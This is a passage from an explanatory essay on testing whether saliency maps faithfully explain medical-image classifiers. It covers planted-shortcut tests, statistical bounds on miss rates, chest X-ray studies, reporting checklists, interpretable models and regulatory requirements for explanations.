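The hospital should set its limits on false alarms and misses before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever rates it gets. A developer who plans to test every highlighted letter by swapping it can tolerate many false alarms but few misses. A doctor who may overrule a diagnosis because of a map needs both rates to be low.

The test design also needs to be set in advance. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared seven saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, were consistently the best at explaining a particular class, but which of the two ranked first depended on the test setup.

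The hospital can measure the error rates with a planted-shortcut test, in which reviewers judge from the saliency maps alone which networks rely on letters planted in the training images.

A perfect result on a small test can be misleading. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

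$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Misses | Planted cases | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 10% |
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0 | 299 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 60 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 93 | 5.0% |

So zero misses in 60 planted cases is still compatible with a miss rate of about 5%. To bring that upper limit down to 1%, the hospital needs about 300 planted cases.

The cases also have to be independent, and what counts as a case depends on the conclusion. Films from 60 patients may be enough for a conclusion about single films ("the letter drove this score"). For a conclusion about networks ("this network relies on the letter"), 60 films from one network count as a single case. Even with no misses across ten separately trained networks, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

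The same calculation applies to false alarms, which matter more when the fault is rare. Suppose the letter drives the score in 100 of 2,000 films. Reviewers who miss 5% of these and wrongly flag 10% of the rest will flag 95 films correctly and 190 wrongly, so two out of three warnings will be false.

For the hospital's letter, the three kinds of evidence establish different things.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
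|---|---|---|
| The map highlights the letter | The letter is worth testing | Whether the score depends on it |
| Swapping letters moves the score much more than swapping random patches | The score depends on the letter in films like these | Whether there are other shortcuts |
| Reviewers identify the networks that rely on planted letters | How often verdicts from maps are right for such letters | Whether the hospital's own network relies on its letter |

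### What hospital studies have found

Much of the clinical research tests whether a map highlights the place where a radiologist sees the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. All seven methods matched the outlines less closely than a separate group of radiologists did. For Grad-CAM, the best method overall, the overlap was about a quarter lower on average than for that second group, and the gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

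As a baseline for saliency methods, Arun and colleagues averaged the outlines of every pneumothorax in their training and validation data and used the result as the map for every patient. On a measure of localization where 1 is perfect, this fixed map scored 0.142. Only XRAI did significantly better, at 0.224, while a network trained to outline pneumothoraces scored 0.404. On pneumonia, the fixed map scored 0.465 and again beat every method but XRAI. Several saliency methods were therefore less useful for locating the disease than a map that was the same for every patient.

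These studies measure plausibility, so low scores don't prove that the maps are unfaithful. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for classifiers. If a network relies on the drain, a faithful map highlights it and gets a poor score for missing the pneumothorax. The results do rule out using these maps in place of a radiologist's outline.

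Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran the most direct test of the fourth conclusion, that a score is wrong, in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on X-rays from one US hospital and examined 303,768 decisions per network across that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false positives, so there were many errors to catch.

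For each map, they divided the share of the attribution that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the image. If 80% of the attribution falls on a chest that fills half the image, the ratio is 1.6. A doctor who checks by eye that the attribution falls in the right place is making a similar judgement.

At the training hospital, a correct finding from DenseNet-121 had a higher ratio than a wrong one 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. The network's confidence (how far its score was from the decision threshold) was higher for the correct finding 65% of the time. In Hanoi, the ratio was better than chance, at 62%, but confidence was better still, at 69%. Adding the ratio to an error detector based on confidence improved this figure by no more than about one percentage point at any site.

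In Hanoi, adding the ratio made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse. At the training hospital, errors had been slightly more common when maps concentrated on the chest, so the detector learned to treat such maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, errors were less common with these maps. Chapagai and colleagues think the different mix of findings at each hospital caused much of this reversal. Even when they refitted the detector with Hanoi's data, the maps didn't improve the detection of false positives.

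The result is especially telling for DenseNet-121 because Grad-CAM's formula fits that network exactly. The network averages its last feature map over all locations and then applies a linear layer. The unclipped map $M_c$ for a class therefore satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c),$$

where $z_c$ is the class score, $b_c$ its bias and $H \times W$ the number of locations, here 10 by 10. The map redistributes the score over the image with nothing left over, and it also changed when the researchers randomized the last layer. It still couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A confident false positive comes from strong apparent evidence for the disease, and that evidence lies in the chest too.

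One ratio doesn't capture everything a radiologist might notice in a map, and Chapagai and colleagues didn't test readers. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a test in which three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading took about 25% less time. But the reading with maps always came second, so the radiologists had already seen every scan. A fair comparison would randomize the order and include a second reading without maps. It would also show some readers only the model's prediction, because Arun and colleagues cite a study in which adding maps brought no improvement over the prediction alone.

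### Recording the settings and repeating the checks

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which they describe as a proposal, not an agreed standard. A record for the hospital's network might look like this (the settings are invented).

| Item | Entry for the X-ray network |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Version 3.1, score for pneumothorax before conversion to a probability |
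| Features and display | Single pixels, signs kept, no smoothing |
| Baseline | 100 healthy films from the same scanners |
| Meaning of "absent" | Pixel takes its value from a baseline film |
| Path or sampling | Straight path, 200 points |
| Axioms | Completeness and linearity hold, relative to these baselines |
| Approximation error | Scores sum to within 1%, ranking unchanged with 400 points |
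| Sanity check | Map changes when the last layer is random |
| Faithfulness and stability | Results of the deletion and noise tests |
| Known failure modes | White letters can get large scores |

The checklist makes a map reproducible and forces people to disclose choices such as the baseline, but someone could fill in all ten items without saying what the map is for. In their example of a credit model, Sarpong and Commey report that the explanations passed a randomization test and had an error of 0.012 on a faithfulness measure. Neither result measures how often a reason given to an applicant would be right. The hospital should add to the checklist the conclusion from step 1, the error rates it set beforehand, and the number of planted cases and misses.

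A complete record also helps when two methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they treat absent features, and then measuring each method's approximation error. A disagreement is evidence about the methods only if it remains after these checks.

Retraining can change which features a network uses, so old results don't apply to a new version. The reversal in Hanoi shows that they may not apply at a new hospital either, even with the same network. The swap takes little enough work to repeat every time. The planted test takes much more, so the hospital might reserve it for changes to the architecture, the training data or the saliency method.

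### Doing without saliency maps

One alternative is an interpretable model, simple enough for people to follow its calculation, such as a short list of rules. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, urging people to use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her example was a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use.

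The case for interpretable models is that their explanations are faithful, because the explanation is the model's own calculation. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a completely faithful explanation of an opaque model would make the model interpretable, so any explanation that falls short of this must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument proves less than it seems to, because a marker swap correctly answers one question about a network without reproducing the rest of it.

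A simple model is the better choice for a high-stakes decision when it predicts as well as a complex one, as may happen with tables of a dozen features. But Haufe and colleagues point out that the best linear model also gives weight to suppressor variables, so a doctor can misinterpret a list of weights just as easily as a saliency map. The choice is harder for X-rays because no short rule works on raw pixels. A designer could use networks to measure things like the width of the air gap and then combine the measurements with a simple formula, but those networks would need testing for shortcuts too.

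If the hospital mainly wants to show doctors where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to locate it. Its outlines can be checked against a radiologist's. This approach requires more labelled films but no theory of attribution.

The other alternative is to give no explanation and test the predictions more strictly. Afroogh and colleagues favour this, and would have experts certify a system by comparing its predictions with established knowledge and real outcomes. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, likewise concludes that explanation methods can't in general justify decisions, though they may provide useful extra information.

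Chapagai and colleagues' results support this approach. When they kept only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's positive findings in Hanoi, the share of false ones fell from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half whose maps were most concentrated on the chest lowered it only to 50%. They also found a more serious problem that no heatmap would fix. With the threshold chosen at the training hospital, DenseNet-121 detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs there but less than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the films well. A few hundred labelled local films would be better used to reset that threshold than to validate maps.

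However, *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* warns that high performance alone doesn't show whether a model has learned clinically relevant features. If the test films have the same letters and chest drains as the training films, a network that relies on them will pass an ordinary accuracy test. The test set therefore has to break the links between these cues and the diagnosis by including untreated patients who have no drain, emergency films with clinic letters, and films from other hospitals.

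The hospital in the example would do best to test predictions in this way, use swaps for every suspected shortcut, and let developers use maps to look for others. It shouldn't show doctors a heatmap as reassurance about an individual patient unless a controlled study has shown that doctors make better decisions with such heatmaps.

### What regulators ask for

Some organisations have to give explanations whether or not they find them useful. As Haufe and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable users to interpret the output and use it appropriately (Article 13). This requirement was originally due to apply to uses such as credit scoring from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so organisations need to check which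 dates apply. Article 13 doesn't prescribe saliency maps, and a map that misleads doctors is unlikely to help them use the output appropriately.

In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency for medical devices. The principles encourage makers to tell users about a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and, where available, how it reaches its outputs.

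Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary on the regulation describes two ways to choose these reasons in a scoring system, each with a different baseline in the attribution sense. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed.

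Different baselines can give different reasons for the same decision. A bank might score applicants by adding twice their income, in tens of thousands of dollars, to their years in their current job. It rejects someone who earns 20,000 dollars and has been in the job for one year. The average applicant earns 40,000 dollars and has three years in the job, so compared with the average, the rejected applicant loses 4 points on income and 2 on years. If those who just passed average 30,000 dollars and six years, the applicant loses 2 points on income and 5 on years compared with them, and the main reason becomes time in the job. An applicant who wants to be approved next time would probably learn more from the second comparison.

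In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance for banks on model risk. It divided validation into evaluating a model's conceptual soundness, monitoring the model over time, and comparing its predictions with what happened. If a bank validated its explanations the same way, the axioms behind SHAP would count towards conceptual soundness, but the bank would still have to show how often the reasons it gave were right.
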